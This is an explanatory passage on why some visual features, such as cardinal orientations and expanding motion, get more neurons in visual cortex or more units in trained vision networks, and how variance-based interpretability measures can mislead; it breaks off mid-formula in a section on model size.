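# Why some visual features get more neurons than others in brains and artificial networks, and how this affects interpretation

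## What it means for a feature to be over-represented

A feature is a property of an image, such as the orientation of an edge, its colour or its direction of motion. A feature, or one value of a feature, is over-represented when it takes up more of a visual system than comparable ones do, through more neurons or stronger signals. These imbalances occur even when a task depends on all the features equally. Neuroscientists have recorded them in visual cortex for decades, and machine-learning researchers have more recently found them in trained artificial networks.

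The best-known case is edge orientation. In cats and ferrets, more neurons in the first visual area of the cortex (V1) respond best to horizontal and vertical edges (the cardinal orientations) than to oblique ones. Single-neuron recordings in macaque monkeys had given conflicting answers, perhaps because they sampled too few cells. Fang, Cai and Lu (2022), in *Orientation anisotropies in macaque visual areas*, instead used optical imaging, which maps preferred orientations across a whole stretch of cortex at once. They found that cardinal orientations were over-represented in macaques too, with about 11% more than an even share in V1 and 25% more in another visual area, V4.

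Over-representation matters when researchers infer what a system computes from its activity, because a feature with more neurons is easier to find and looks more important. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, argue that many standard analyses use the amount of variation a signal causes in the activity as a proxy for its importance. Some methods define importance this way, such as *ICON decomposition* (2026), which audits the concepts a neural network relies on and defines a concept's importance as its share of the variance explained in a layer. But Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that classified two features of its input without error, even though one feature accounted for over half of the variation in its activity and the other for about 5%. They worry about a "streetlight effect", in which a whole field studies the strong signals and overlooks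 weak ones that matter just as much.

### Neurons, units and readout

In the mid-twentieth century, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Many of these cells fire most for a bar at one orientation and less as the bar turns away from it (Lindsay, 2020, *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*). A plot of a cell's response against orientation is called its tuning curve, and the orientation at the peak is the cell's preferred value. Neuroscientists also plot tuning curves for direction of motion, depth and many other features.

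One neuron cannot identify an orientation alone. A cell that prefers vertical may respond equally to a bar tilted 20 degrees to the left and one tilted 20 degrees to the right. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) explains that this ambiguity goes away once a later stage combines the responses of several neurons. The pattern of activity across the whole population is the representation of the image, and the later stage that turns it into a decision is the readout. In a simple model, the readout multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a criterion. Such a readout can at least partly compensate for unequal numbers of neurons by giving the scarcer ones larger weights.

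Much of the evidence on over-representation comes from these areas of primate visual cortex:

- V1, the primary visual cortex, is the first cortical stage. Its neurons respond to edges at particular positions and orientations.
- V4 lies further along the pathway for recognising objects and deals with colour and the parts of shapes. *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4* maps patches of it that respond to curved contours.
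- MT, the middle temporal area, specialises in motion. About 85% of its neurons are selective for direction, against about 15% in V1, according to the review *Auditory and Visual Motion Processing and Integration in the Primate Cerebral Cortex*.
- MST, the medial superior temporal area, also specialises in motion, including the expanding pattern that an observer sees when moving forwards.
- IT, the inferior temporal cortex, ends the object pathway. Its activity distinguishes objects despite changes in their position, size and background.

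A convolutional network copies part of this arrangement. It slides a small filter over every position in the image to map where the filter's pattern occurs, keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood of the map, and passes the result to the next layer of filters. Lindsay compares the successive stages with the areas that run from V1 to IT. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presented the vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words.

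Artificial neurons are called units. In a convolutional network, researchers usually count a filter and its whole map (a "channel") as one unit, because the same weights apply at every position. Counting the units tuned to horizontal edges therefore means counting filters. In V1, each part of the visual field has its own neurons, so percentages from cortex and from networks measure somewhat different things.

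### Number, sharpness, size and variance

The statement that V1 represents cardinal orientations more than oblique ones is ambiguous. It may mean that more neurons have their peak response near horizontal or vertical. It may mean that the neurons with peaks there have narrower tuning curves, so a slight tilt changes their response more, or that their responses are larger. It may also mean that a feature accounts for a large share of the variance in the population's activity.

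A feature can be over-represented in several of these ways at once. *Contrast independence of cardinal preference*, a study of ferrets, describes the cardinal bias as both an excess of neurons and narrower tuning. Its own imaging also showed larger responses to cardinal gratings (patterns of parallel stripes). The excess of neurons stayed the same when the contrast of the gratings fell from 100% to 10%.

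It is often hard to tell whether a measurement reflects more neurons or a difference in how neurons respond. A brain scan that shows a stronger response to horizontal gratings could reflect more neurons or the same number firing harder. Behaviour doesn't settle the question either. In *Neural tuning instantiates prior expectations in the human visual system*, Harrison, Bays and Rideaux (2023) point out that extra neurons at the cardinal orientations (horizontal and vertical) and narrower tuning there predict the same pattern of errors when people judge orientation. To test the two accounts, they recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) from 36 people who watched gratings, then simulated the EEG that each arrangement would produce. In the simulation, narrower tuning at the cardinals made the decoded orientations most precise at the obliques (diagonals), the reverse of what the recordings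 showed. Extra neurons fitted better, and fitted best with about twice as strong a preference for horizontal as for vertical. The evidence is indirect, since the simulation links neurons to scalp sensors by random weights, but it shows that an experiment can detect differences between the two arrangements.

Variance explained belongs to the population as a whole. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measure it with a linear regression that predicts the activity of every unit from the value of one feature. In essence:

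R² = 1 − (mean of ‖φ(I) − W f(I)‖²) / (mean of ‖φ(I)‖²)

I is an input image, f(I) is the value of the feature in it, and φ(I) is the list of the units' activities, with each unit's average subtracted. W holds the regression weights, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The numerator is the variation left after the prediction and the denominator is the total variation, so an R² of 0.9 means the feature's value accounts for 90% of the total. Lampinen and colleagues fit W on one set of inputs and compute R² on another. They also make their features statistically independent, since the same variance could otherwise count toward the R² of two correlated features.

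The regression predicts activity from the feature. A readout does the reverse, and it can recover a feature perfectly even if that feature explains only 1% of the variance in activity, provided that noise does not obscure it. This is why a network can be perfectly accurate on a feature that hardly shows in its activity. Variance is still worth considering, because many of the weak components in a network are noise.

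### Fisher information

For a feature that varies smoothly, such as orientation, there is a more direct measure of how finely a population distinguishes one value from the next. Fisher information measures how sensitive the activity is to a small change in the feature. Write θ for the value of the feature, r for the population's response and p(r|θ) for the probability of that response given that value. Then

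J(θ) = −E[ d²/dθ² log p(r|θ) ]

where E is an average over the responses that θ produces. J is large when a slightly wrong guess at θ makes the observed response much less probable. Kriegeskorte and Wei give the useful special cases. If a neuron has tuning curve f(θ) and Gaussian noise of variance 1, its Fisher information is the squared slope of the curve, f′(θ)². If the noise is independent from neuron to neuron, the population's information is the sum over neurons. And the smallest difference in θ that an observer can reliably detect is at least C/√J(θ), where C is a constant that depends on how the experimenter defines "reliably".

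The response of a neuron that prefers horizontal carries almost no information about small tilts away from horizontal, because its tuning curve is flat at the peak. Neurons with peaks some way to either side provide that information, because their curves are steep near horizontal.

The formula also implies that J alone cannot show how a population achieves its sensitivity. Doubling the number of neurons doubles J, and so does halving the width of every tuning curve in an evenly spaced population, because the squared slopes quadruple but each neuron covers half the range. Doubling the height of the curves multiplies J by four if the noise stays fixed, but by two if the noise is Poisson, meaning that its variance grows with the firing rate (J for each neuron is then f′²/f). *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* estimates Fisher information for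 orientation in people, once from their judgements and once from their neural responses, and finds similar uneven patterns, with more information near the cardinal orientations. That is good evidence of greater sensitivity near those orientations, but it doesn't show whether more neurons, narrower tuning or larger responses produce it.

### A common value and a whole feature

The term "over-representation" is used for comparisons between values of one feature, such as horizontal and other orientations, and for comparisons between different features, such as colour and shape. These comparisons rely on different kinds of evidence.

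Orientations share a scale, so a researcher can count neurons per degree, compare sensitivity at 0 and 45 degrees, and check both against how often each orientation occurs in photographs. Colour and shape have no common scale, so nobody can say whether the step from red to green is larger or smaller than the step from a circle to a square. To compare whole features, researchers therefore tend to use variance explained, which depends on which colours and shapes the experimenter showed. This measure also gives a single number for orientation as a whole, so it does not show whether horizontal has more neurons than oblique.

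Whole features are also hard to compare because different cortical areas specialise in different features. Laamerad, Awada and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetric stimulus representations bias visual perceptual learning*, distinguish this specialisation in motion, shape or colour from the over-representation of particular values of a feature within an area. Most neurons in MT process motion, but this alone does not make motion over-represented in the brain, since other areas process colour and shape.

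Bakhtiari (2024) treats the excess of cortical neurons tuned to horizontal and vertical orientations and the dominance of easily computed features in networks as examples of one phenomenon. The two may well share some causes. But the cortical evidence is mostly about different values of one feature, while the network evidence is largely about one whole feature against another, so applying a result from one to the other requires further argument.

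### A ten-unit example

A feature's share of the variance in a network can differ from its usefulness, as in the following toy example. Suppose that two independent features, A and B, each take the value +1 or −1 with equal probability. Nine units copy A and one unit copies B. Every unit has variance 1, so A explains nine tenths of the total variance and B explains one tenth. Yet a readout can recover both features without error, using any of the nine units for A and the single unit for B.

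Principal component analysis (PCA) would make B look even smaller. PCA finds the direction in which the activity varies most, then the perpendicular direction in which it varies most, and so on. Researchers often keep only the first few of these directions, called components. Here the first component is an equal mixture of the nine A units, with variance 9, and the second is the B unit, with variance 1. A plot of the first component alone shows two clean clusters for A and no trace of B.

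If we add independent Gaussian noise to every unit, the best readout for A averages its nine units, which cuts the noise to a third of its size. B has only one unit, so its noise stays the same.

| Standard deviation of the noise in each unit | Errors on A | Errors on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | practically 0% | 0.003% |
| 0.5 | practically 0% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 2 | 7% | 31% |

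When there is little noise, the readout is almost equally accurate for A and B, even though A explains nine times as much variance. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the readout gets B wrong about one time in six and A about one time in 700. The noise then makes up half of the total variance, so the share explained by A falls to 45% and the share explained by B falls to 5%, which is still a ratio of nine to one.

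The figures stay the same if a single unit that takes the values +3 and −3 replaces the nine A units. A still has variance 9 and B variance 1, and with noise of standard deviation 1 the error rates don't change. Variance explained therefore cannot distinguish nine units with small responses from one with a large response. Having more units also doesn't guarantee accuracy. If the nine A units all share the same noise, averaging them removes none of it, and the readout gets A wrong as often as B, although A still explains nine times as much variance.

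A test on clear images can therefore miss an imbalance that a harder test would reveal. Mice, for instance, discriminate cardinal gratings better than oblique ones, and *A flexible Python-based touchscreen chamber for operant conditioning reveals improved visual perception* links this to the excess of neurons tuned to cardinal orientations in their visual cortex. Weak signals can also bias decisions toward one answer. Bakhtiari suggests that a readout which has come to depend on the over-represented feature works well when that feature is strong but tends to classify it as absent when the signal is faint.

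## Recordings from visual cortex

People distinguish the orientations of two lines better when the lines are close to horizontal or vertical than when they are oblique. This is called the oblique effect, and many other mammals show it too. A simple explanation, which Westheimer examined in *Meridional anisotropy in visual processing* (2003), is that V1 has relatively few neurons that prefer oblique orientations. Neuroscientists test this by counting neurons by preferred orientation, but their counts have disagreed for decades.

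### Counting neurons by orientation

Imaging studies broadly agree that cardinal orientations take up more cortex than obliques. Wang, Ding and Yunokuchi (2003), in *Difference in the representation of cardinal and oblique contours*, imaged area 18, next to V1, in 12 adult cats and found a difference between the two kinds of contour. Active cortex reflects light slightly differently from resting cortex, so a camera can map the patches that respond to each orientation. Wang and colleagues judged a patch active from both the size of the optical change and its statistical significance, so the active area would grow whether a contour drove more neurons or drove the same neurons harder.

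Recordings from single neurons are less consistent. *Testing Neuronal Accounts of Anisotropic Motion Perception with Computational Modelling* reviews the dispute. Some studies found a strong preference for cardinal orientations among neurons in macaque V1, but many others found none, or a trend too weak to be significant. In *Oblique effect in visual area 2 of macaque monkeys*, Shen, Tao and colleagues measured tuning in a fairly large sample of neurons from anaesthetised macaques. They found a clear oblique effect in V2, the next area after V1, but not in V1. The effect in V2 was stronger among neurons that preferred fine detail.

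The studies may disagree partly because many of them pooled neurons that respond at the centre of gaze with neurons that respond in the periphery. In macaque V1, the excess of neurons preferring horizontal and vertical orientations was significant only among the central neurons.

Sample size probably matters as well. Using optical imaging, Fang, Cai and Lu found that cardinal orientations took up about 11% more than an even share of cortical area in macaque V1 and 25% more in V4. If "cardinal" means within 22.5 degrees of horizontal or vertical, which covers half of all orientations, an 11% excess means that 55.5% of neurons prefer cardinal orientations instead of 50%. A study would need roughly 650 independently sampled neurons to have an 80% chance of detecting that excess at the usual 5% significance level, and about 120 to detect a 25% excess. These figures are only a guide because they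 treat cortical area as a count of neurons, but a study of one or two hundred cells could easily find the excess in a later area and miss it in V1.

Electrodes do not sample neurons independently. In cats and monkeys, the neurons beneath any one point on the surface of V1 tend to share a preferred orientation, so an electrode that goes straight down repeatedly records neurons with the same preference. A hundred neurons from ten such penetrations therefore give much less information about how common each preference is than a hundred from scattered places. Electrodes also tend to miss cells that seldom fire.

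Two-photon microscopy avoids some of these problems. Neurons labelled with a fluorescent dye change brightness when active, and the microscope images all the labelled cells in a thin plane of tissue, including quiet ones. *A flexible Python-based touchscreen chamber for operant conditioning* (Wiesbrock, Musall and Kampa, 2022) describes two-photon imaging of mice in which more V1 neurons responded to cardinal gratings than to oblique ones.

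A single imaging plane can still show an apparent bias by chance. *Sensitivity Profile for Orientation Selectivity in the Visual Cortex of Goggle-Reared Mice* shows one from a normally reared mouse with an apparent bias towards horizontal. Of the plane's 66 orientation-selective neurons, 15 (23%) shared the most common preference. If the test orientations were 30 degrees apart, as the reported preferences suggest, there were six possible preferences and an even share would be 11 neurons. Even if all six were equally common in the cortex, the largest group in a sample of 66 would reach 15 by chance about two times in three. The experimenters imaged about three planes per animal, and an excess of this size is convincing only when many planes agree.

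### More neurons, narrower tuning or larger responses

There is evidence for all three differences. Since the 1970s, single-neuron studies have found narrower and steeper tuning curves among neurons that prefer cardinal orientations. The two-photon work on mice found that more neurons responded to cardinal gratings and that their responses were stronger. In ferrets, as described earlier, all three differences occur together.

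The size of the response is the least settled of these, because brain scans of people give opposite results. Furmanski and Engel (2000), in *An oblique effect in human primary visual cortex*, found weaker activity for obliques using functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen. Several other scanning studies in the review of the dispute found the same, but some found stronger activity.

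A possible reason is that a scan combines the number of responding neurons with how strongly each one fires. Broad tuning also increases the signal, because more neurons respond to any one grating. If cardinal neurons are more numerous but more narrowly tuned, the two differences have opposite effects, and the total signal could be stronger for either cardinal or oblique gratings.

The EEG recordings by Harrison, Bays and Rideaux supported extra neurons more than narrower tuning. This doesn't contradict the single-neuron evidence, since both differences can exist in the same cortex and a scalp electrode picks up activity from several areas at once. Overall, extra neurons have the best support, and narrower tuning also contributes in at least some cells.

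It is much less certain whether horizontal is favoured over vertical. Harrison and colleagues' simulation favoured horizontal, but this is an inference from scalp signals. Direct counts are complicated by the radial bias, which is the tendency of visual cortex to respond more to lines that point towards the centre of gaze. These lines are horizontal for neurons that respond to places left or right of the centre, and vertical for neurons that respond to places above or below it. Recordings from one small region of cortex could therefore show an excess of either orientation, even if V1 as a whole favours neither.

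### From neurons to the oblique effect

Even with an exact count, we would not know whether the extra neurons cause the oblique effect. Wiesbrock and colleagues looked for the effect in mice using a task in which a mouse had to touch the correct one of two gratings on a touchscreen. Eight mice learned in parallel to choose a horizontal grating over a vertical one and a 45-degree grating over a 135-degree one. They did better on the cardinal pair early in training, but about equally well on both pairs after prolonged practice.

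A second experiment measured the smallest difference in orientation that the mice could detect. The difference between the gratings shrank by 3 degrees after each correct choice and grew by 8 degrees after each error, a procedure that settles at the difference a mouse judges correctly about 73% of the time. Mice trained only on oblique targets reached about the same threshold as mice trained only on cardinal ones. Mice that switched from cardinal to oblique targets did worse than either group, so the order of training mattered more than the orientation.

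Practice removed the cardinal advantage, which suggests that the number of neurons does not fully determine performance. Training may have changed the tuning of the neurons or increased the weight that the readout gives to the scarcer oblique neurons. Recording from the same mice before and after training could distinguish these possibilities. To find out whether an animal depends on the extra neurons, researchers would have to silence or stimulate them and see whether its judgements change.

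Recordings from adult animals don't reveal the cause of an imbalance either. The cardinal excess fits natural scenes, which contain more horizontal and vertical edges than oblique ones, but animals could inherit it or acquire it by looking at such scenes. Separating the two explanations requires rearing experiments.

### Expanding motion in MST

MST has a much larger imbalance, between the expanding pattern an observer sees when moving forwards and the contracting pattern seen when moving backwards. Laamerad and colleagues, who used these patterns to study human learning, collected three estimates of the share of MST neurons that prefer expansion: 70% from Saito and colleagues in 1986, 84% from Graziano and colleagues in 1994 and 87% from Heuer and Britten in 2004. They set the share at 80% in their model.

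Graziano, Andersen and Snowden (1994) recorded from neurons in MSTd, the upper part of MST, in two awake rhesus monkeys for *Tuning of MST Neurons to Spiral Motions*. Earlier experimenters had used hand-held or projected patterns whose texture changed size and density as it expanded. Graziano and colleagues used moving dots and matched every pattern for size, density and speed, so that only the overall direction of motion differed. They also added spirals, which combine rotation with expansion or contraction.

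This puts the patterns on a circle, like compass directions. Expansion and contraction are opposite each other, the two directions of rotation lie halfway between them, and the four spirals fill the gaps. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a smooth tuning curve around the circle and assigned the neuron to whichever of the eight patterns was nearest the curve's peak. The table gives the results for the 57 neurons with a good fit, beside the number expected from an even spread around the circle.

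| Preferred motion | Neurons | Even spread |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 24 | 7 |
| Expanding spirals (two) | 16 | 14 |
| Rotation (two directions) | 9 | 14 |
| Contracting spirals (two) | 4 | 14 |
| Contraction | 4 | 7 |

Expansion has more than three times its even share of neurons, while the expanding spirals have only slightly more than theirs. The percentage favoring expansion depends on which neurons are counted. Pure expansion accounts for 42% of all 57 neurons, and expansion and expanding spirals together account for 70%. Leaving out the rotation neurons raises the second figure to 83%. Among neurons that prefer either pure expansion or pure contraction, 86% prefer expansion. Laamerad and colleagues cite 84%, which is close to these last two figures. The spread between 70% and 87% in the literature may therefore be due as much to counting rules as to differences between the monkeys.

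The choice of stimuli has a similar effect. Earlier recordings from 220 MST neurons had found that 34% responded to two of the basic kinds of motion (straight, circular and radial) and 29% to all three. Graziano and colleagues suspected that many such neurons preferred a motion in between. A neuron that prefers an expanding clockwise spiral will respond fairly well to both expansion and clockwise rotation, so in an experiment without spirals it appears to have two preferences. Their own set of stimuli was also incomplete, since nine of the 33 neurons they also tested with dots moving in straight lines responded better to those than to any expansion, contraction, rotation or spiral.

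The excess in MST seems to be in the number of neurons rather than in how sharply they are tuned. Tuning curves had almost the same average width in spiral neurons as in neurons that preferred expansion, contraction or rotation (standard deviations of 60 and 62 degrees around the circle). This comparison pools expansion neurons with contraction and rotation neurons, so it would miss a difference confined to expansion neurons, but it shows no sign that neurons with more common preferences are more sharply tuned.

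Graziano and colleagues showed small patterns at five overlapping positions, so that the dots in the regions of overlap moved in different directions depending on where the pattern was centred. None of the 52 neurons in this test reversed its preference. A neuron that preferred expansion did so wherever the pattern appeared, so it was not simply responding to one direction of motion at one place.

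Some of the imbalance may nonetheless begin before MST. When a pattern expands around the centre of gaze, every part of it moves outward, and macaque MT has a bias towards motion in that direction. Since MT supplies much of the input to MST, this bias could make it easier for expansion neurons to form there. *Optic flow in human vision* (Holliday and Meese, 2008) found signs of the same bias in people, whose brain activity produced a stronger magnetic signal for expansion near the fold of cortex that contains V1. Here too, a stronger signal need not mean more neurons.

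### Depth, shape, darkness and the centre of gaze

Laamerad and colleagues also list horizontal disparities and circular shapes among the stimuli that produce stronger responses in visual cortex. A disparity is a difference between the positions of an object's image in the two eyes. Because the eyes are side by side, differences in depth mostly produce horizontal disparities. The recordings they cite for the horizontal disparity bias come from MT.

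Neurons' shape preferences are harder to count than their orientation preferences. V4 contains patches that respond to curved contours, but a fair comparison of curved with straight contours would need an agreed range of shapes. An experimenter who shows twenty curves and five straight edges gives each neuron four times as many chances to respond best to a curve as to a straight edge. Orientation doesn't have this problem because its range is a closed circle, which an experimenter can sample at equal steps.

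In macaque V1, responses to black also dominate responses to white. The two are relatively simple to compare because a stimulus can be darker or lighter than its background by the same amount.

Position in the visual field is the clearest case of unequal neuron numbers. The centre of gaze takes up much more of V1's surface than an equal area of the periphery. This is called cortical magnification, and it matches behaviour, since people see fine detail only near the centre of gaze. Cortical magnification also affects counts of neurons tuned to other features. If the excess of neurons preferring cardinal orientations is confined to central vision, as the macaque recordings suggest, then the percentage measured across V1 depends on how many central neurons the sample includes.

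### Neurons with two features

All these counts label each neuron only by the feature that excites it most. Recent recordings suggest that this leaves out much of what many neurons respond to. Researchers recorded from 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4 while macaques viewed thousands of natural images, with two animals for each area. They then trained "digital twins", artificial networks that predict each neuron's response to a new image. They discarded the neurons that the networks predicted poorly, which left 443 in V1 and 205 in V4. They used the twins to predict each remaining neuron's response to 1.2 million images, far more than any monkey could view in an experiment.

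Many of the neurons fired steadily even when the screen was blank, and some images raised this firing while others lowered it. The most suppressive images resembled one another about as closely as the most exciting ones did, so a specific feature seemed to suppress each neuron. In V1, this feature was sometimes an edge at right angles to the preferred one, but it could also be a different texture or level of detail. In V4, a neuron might respond to one combination of colour and shape and fall below its resting rate for another. No obvious rule linked a neuron's exciting and suppressing features, and a feature that excited one neuron often suppressed others. Other neurons were almost silent except in response to a few images, and these neurons had no clear suppressing feature.

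Most of this evidence comes from predicted responses, but the researchers checked the twins against the recordings. In the neurons that fired steadily, the test image that a twin predicted would be least exciting tended to push the real neuron below its resting rate. They found the same pattern in three visual areas of mice. Two features describe a neuron only roughly. In V4, an image's similarity to the most and least exciting images explained on average 23% of the variance in the predicted responses of these neurons, compared with 4% for random images.

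Suppression can change which feature appears over-represented. Suppose that 60 of 100 neurons prefer feature A and 40 prefer feature B, but B also suppresses 30 of the neurons that prefer A. A leads 60 to 40 if we count neurons by preferred feature, but B leads 70 to 60 if we count the neurons whose firing changes when each feature appears. A readout can use a fall in firing as well as a rise, since Fisher information depends on the square of the tuning curve's slope.

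Standard analyses can easily miss suppression. Graziano and colleagues, for instance, excluded six of their 75 responsive MST neurons from one comparison because their method could not handle neurons with inhibitory responses. A recount that included suppression could shrink the cardinal excess in V1, enlarge it or leave it unchanged, depending on which orientations suppress responses.

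## Surveys of units in trained vision networks

Researchers who study an artificial network can record every unit's response to as many images as they like and read the weights that connect the units, so they do not have to sample the network's neurons. Deciding what each unit responds to is still hard.

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI tried to do this for all 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1, a network that Google built in 2014 to classify photographs. The network was trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand categories. The researchers sorted the units into families that respond to similar things.

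| Layer | Units | Some of the families |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | Edge filters and colour-contrast detectors (85% together) |
| 2 | 64 | Edge filters that tolerate small shifts in position |
| 3 | 192 | Line detectors (about 25%), tiny curves, corners, textures |
| 4 | 256 | Curves, small circles, triangles, high-low frequency detectors (15 units, 6%) |
| 5 | 480 | Object boundaries, curves (10 units, 2%), fur, crude heads |

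The figure for the first layer comes from *Distill*, an item about the survey in the newsletter Dynamically Typed. An edge filter responds to a light-dark edge at one orientation, much as many V1 neurons do. A colour-contrast detector responds where a colour meets its near-opposite, such as blue beside yellow.

### Sorting units into families

For each unit, the researchers looked at the photographs that activated it most and at its connections to the layers before and after. They also used feature visualisation, in which a computer starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it until it activates the unit as strongly as possible. They studied some units for months and others for a few minutes. They described the families as ad hoc, and suspected that some were real groupings and others merely convenient.

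The fur detectors respond to fur that parts like the hair on a person's head. They probably reflect the training images, since more than a hundred of ImageNet's thousand categories are dog breeds. The survey covered only one set of training images, so it could not show whether the detectors would disappear if the dog images were removed.

The size of a family is a poor guide to its importance. A convolutional network does not rotate its filters, so it needs several units to detect a curve in all its rotations but only one to detect a circle. Edge filters also tend to come in pairs, one the negative of the other, because a single filter misses edges whose light and dark sides are swapped. A family may therefore be large only because its feature looks different when it is rotated or when light and dark are swapped. Family sizes also do not show whether a network is more sensitive to horizontal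 edges than to oblique ones, which has to be measured directly.

Automatic sorting can also leave units unlabelled or give them misleading labels. MIT CSAIL matched units to a fixed list of concepts by measuring how much the image area where a unit fires overlaps the area that people had labelled with the concept. In the first layer of AlexNet, an influential 2012 network, only 13 of 96 units passed the low threshold of 4% overlap. One of the 13 was labelled "sky", although a first-layer filter covers only a small patch of the image. In InceptionV1, inspection showed that a unit whose best match was "cat" responds to whiskers pointing left.

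*Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Tripp, Wong and Taylor, 2020) presents a method that searches for the image properties that account for most of the variance in a group of units, without using a list of concepts. The method recovered the known properties in InceptionV1's first two layers, but these are the easiest layers, and people already agree on them.

### Testing the curve detectors

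The OpenAI researchers tested the ten curve detectors in the fifth layer much more thoroughly than the other families. A unit that fires at photographs of curves might really be responding to something that often appears with curves. For example, many of the photographs that most strongly activated one of the ten showed clocks.

To rule this out, the researchers drew their own curves and varied the orientation and radius in small steps. Some drawings excited the units up to 24 standard deviations above their average response to ImageNet. Each unit responded most strongly to a different orientation, and where one unit's response faded, another's began. Units that respond to two orientations partly filled the gaps that the ten left in the circle of orientations. Changing a curve's colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

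A unit could pass these tests by responding to any edge with the right slope, so the researchers also drew corners made of two straight lines. The units responded weakly to sharp corners and more strongly as the corners became rounder.

The results for photographs were less clear. One researcher sorted more than 800 image patches by eye, without seeing how strongly the unit had responded. Nearly all the patches that excited the unit strongly contained a curve at about the right orientation. But weak responses were far more common, and many of the patches that caused them had no obvious curve. When the researchers weighted each response by its strength, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attributed much of the rest to faint curves that the sorter had missed. They also found that a barely visible change to a drawn curve could shift a unit's response by several standard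 deviations.

Few units in any network have behaviour as well documented as the curve family's, which makes the family a good test for other methods. A method that finds features automatically should find curves at every orientation. Gorton (2024) ran this test on sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activity from a few active elements of a large learned dictionary, and found curve features that the known family of units lacked.

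### High-low frequency detectors in networks and mice

Neuroscientists had already found curve-selective neurons in animals, so finding curve detectors in a network was not very surprising. The 15 high-low frequency detectors in the fourth layer were less expected. Each responds to fine detail on one side and a smooth or blurred area on the other, for example where a hummingbird's feathers meet an out-of-focus background.

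*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) studies units that respond where fine detail meets coarse detail. It tests them with drawn patterns, as in the work on curves, and traces their connections. Each detector combines the same two groups of earlier units, one for fine detail and one for coarse, and only the spatial arrangement differs between detectors. Of the 20 fifth-layer units most strongly connected to these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. The detectors make up only 6% of their layer, but they can pick up boundaries that an edge filter would miss, because an object can differ from its background in sharpness without differing in brightness.

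Because some neurons in macaque cortex are selective for blur, Entezari and Bair (2019) showed AlexNet the simple shapes that experimenters had used with the monkeys. Many of the network's units were selective for blur, and a prominent group responded to boundaries between blurred and sharp regions.

Recordings from mice now suggest that V1 has a related kind of neuron. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained digital twins of neurons on the neurons' recorded responses to 5,100 photographs. For each neuron, they generated 20 images that differed from each other as much as possible while still exciting its twin almost as strongly as the best image. In many neurons, the images differed in only one part of the receptive field. That part could contain almost any crop of a particular texture, while the other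 part had to contain a fixed pattern.

The texture part had finer detail than the fixed part in about 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, and coarser detail in about 5%. Ding and colleagues also replaced the objects and backgrounds in bird photographs with gratings. The twins predicted that 99% of the neurons would respond best to an image containing a boundary, and for 39% the preferred boundary was marked only by a difference in fineness. Simulated simple and complex cells, the textbook types of V1 neuron, mostly preferred a single uniform grating.

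Many of these results are predictions, but the researchers tested the two-part structure by showing generated images to the same mice. Images built from a fixed part and a texture part produced 86% of the response to the original 20, while images made of texture alone produced 31%.

The 77% figure for mouse V1 and the 6% figure for a layer of InceptionV1 can't be compared directly, because the neurons and units were chosen by different criteria. The mouse figure includes every neuron with a reliable difference in fineness between its two parts, however small, whereas people picked out the 15 InceptionV1 units because the pattern was striking. The neurons are also more selective than the units. Replacing the fixed part with random pieces of photographs cut their response to 55%, so a smooth area beside a detailed one isn't enough for a full response.

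### Recurrence across networks

High-low frequency detectors also occur in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. A version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places also has some likely examples. Edge filters and colour detectors are even more widespread. AlexNet's first two layers are split into two halves with no connections between them. *Branch Specialization* reports that black-and-white edge filters formed in one half and colour detectors in the other, though nobody designed the halves to differ.

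Networks probably develop similar features because they face similar problems and have similar means of solving them. Training strengthens a feature only if later layers can use it, and almost any task with photographs benefits from finding the boundaries of objects. Detecting boundaries depends on detecting edges, colour changes and differences in sharpness, so those features have to form in earlier layers, which would also explain why they appear at similar depths in different networks. But most of these networks share a convolutional design and were trained on ImageNet, so the similarities could partly reflect those choices.

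Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for recurring units in a much wider range of models. They compared vision transformers, some trained to match images with captions and others to generate images or fill in missing parts. They showed each pair of models the same 50,000 generated images and correlated every unit in one with every unit in the other, position by position. They counted two units as shared if each was the other's closest match. Untrained networks had very few shared units, so the recurrence comes from training rather than from the architecture or the matching procedure.

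### Model size and units with several features

The vision models in this study had about 80 million to 5 billion parameters and 40,000 to 600,000 units. The number of shared units grew as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many units therefore has about three to five times as many shared units, so the fraction of units that are shared falls by half or more.

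Many of the other units respond to a mixture of things. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* notes that even in InceptionV1, some units in later layers respond to several unrelated concepts. To measure how common this is, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, the 20 images that most strongly activated a unit, with maps of where it fired, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. They did this for five sets of 100 shared units and five sets of 100 others at each model size. As models grew, the proportion of units judged to respond to a single feature rose among shared units and fell among the rest. This happened in all three kinds of vision model they tested this way.

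GPT-5.4 is an imperfect judge. When asked which of ten new images would excite a unit, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its judgments also depend on what counts as one feature, since a unit that responds to cats and dogs is selective for mammals but not for a species. Matching units between networks also favours selective ones, because two networks are unlikely to mix the same unrelated features in the same proportions. This would explain why shared units are more selective, but it less easily explains why the gap widens with size.

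Dravid and colleagues explain the widening gap as the result of a limited budget. In their model, features compete to have a unit to themselves. The feature ranked r in importance is worth r^(−β), with β greater than 1, and s_r measures how cleanly one unit isolates it from the others. A network with N units maximises

Σ r^(−β) log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

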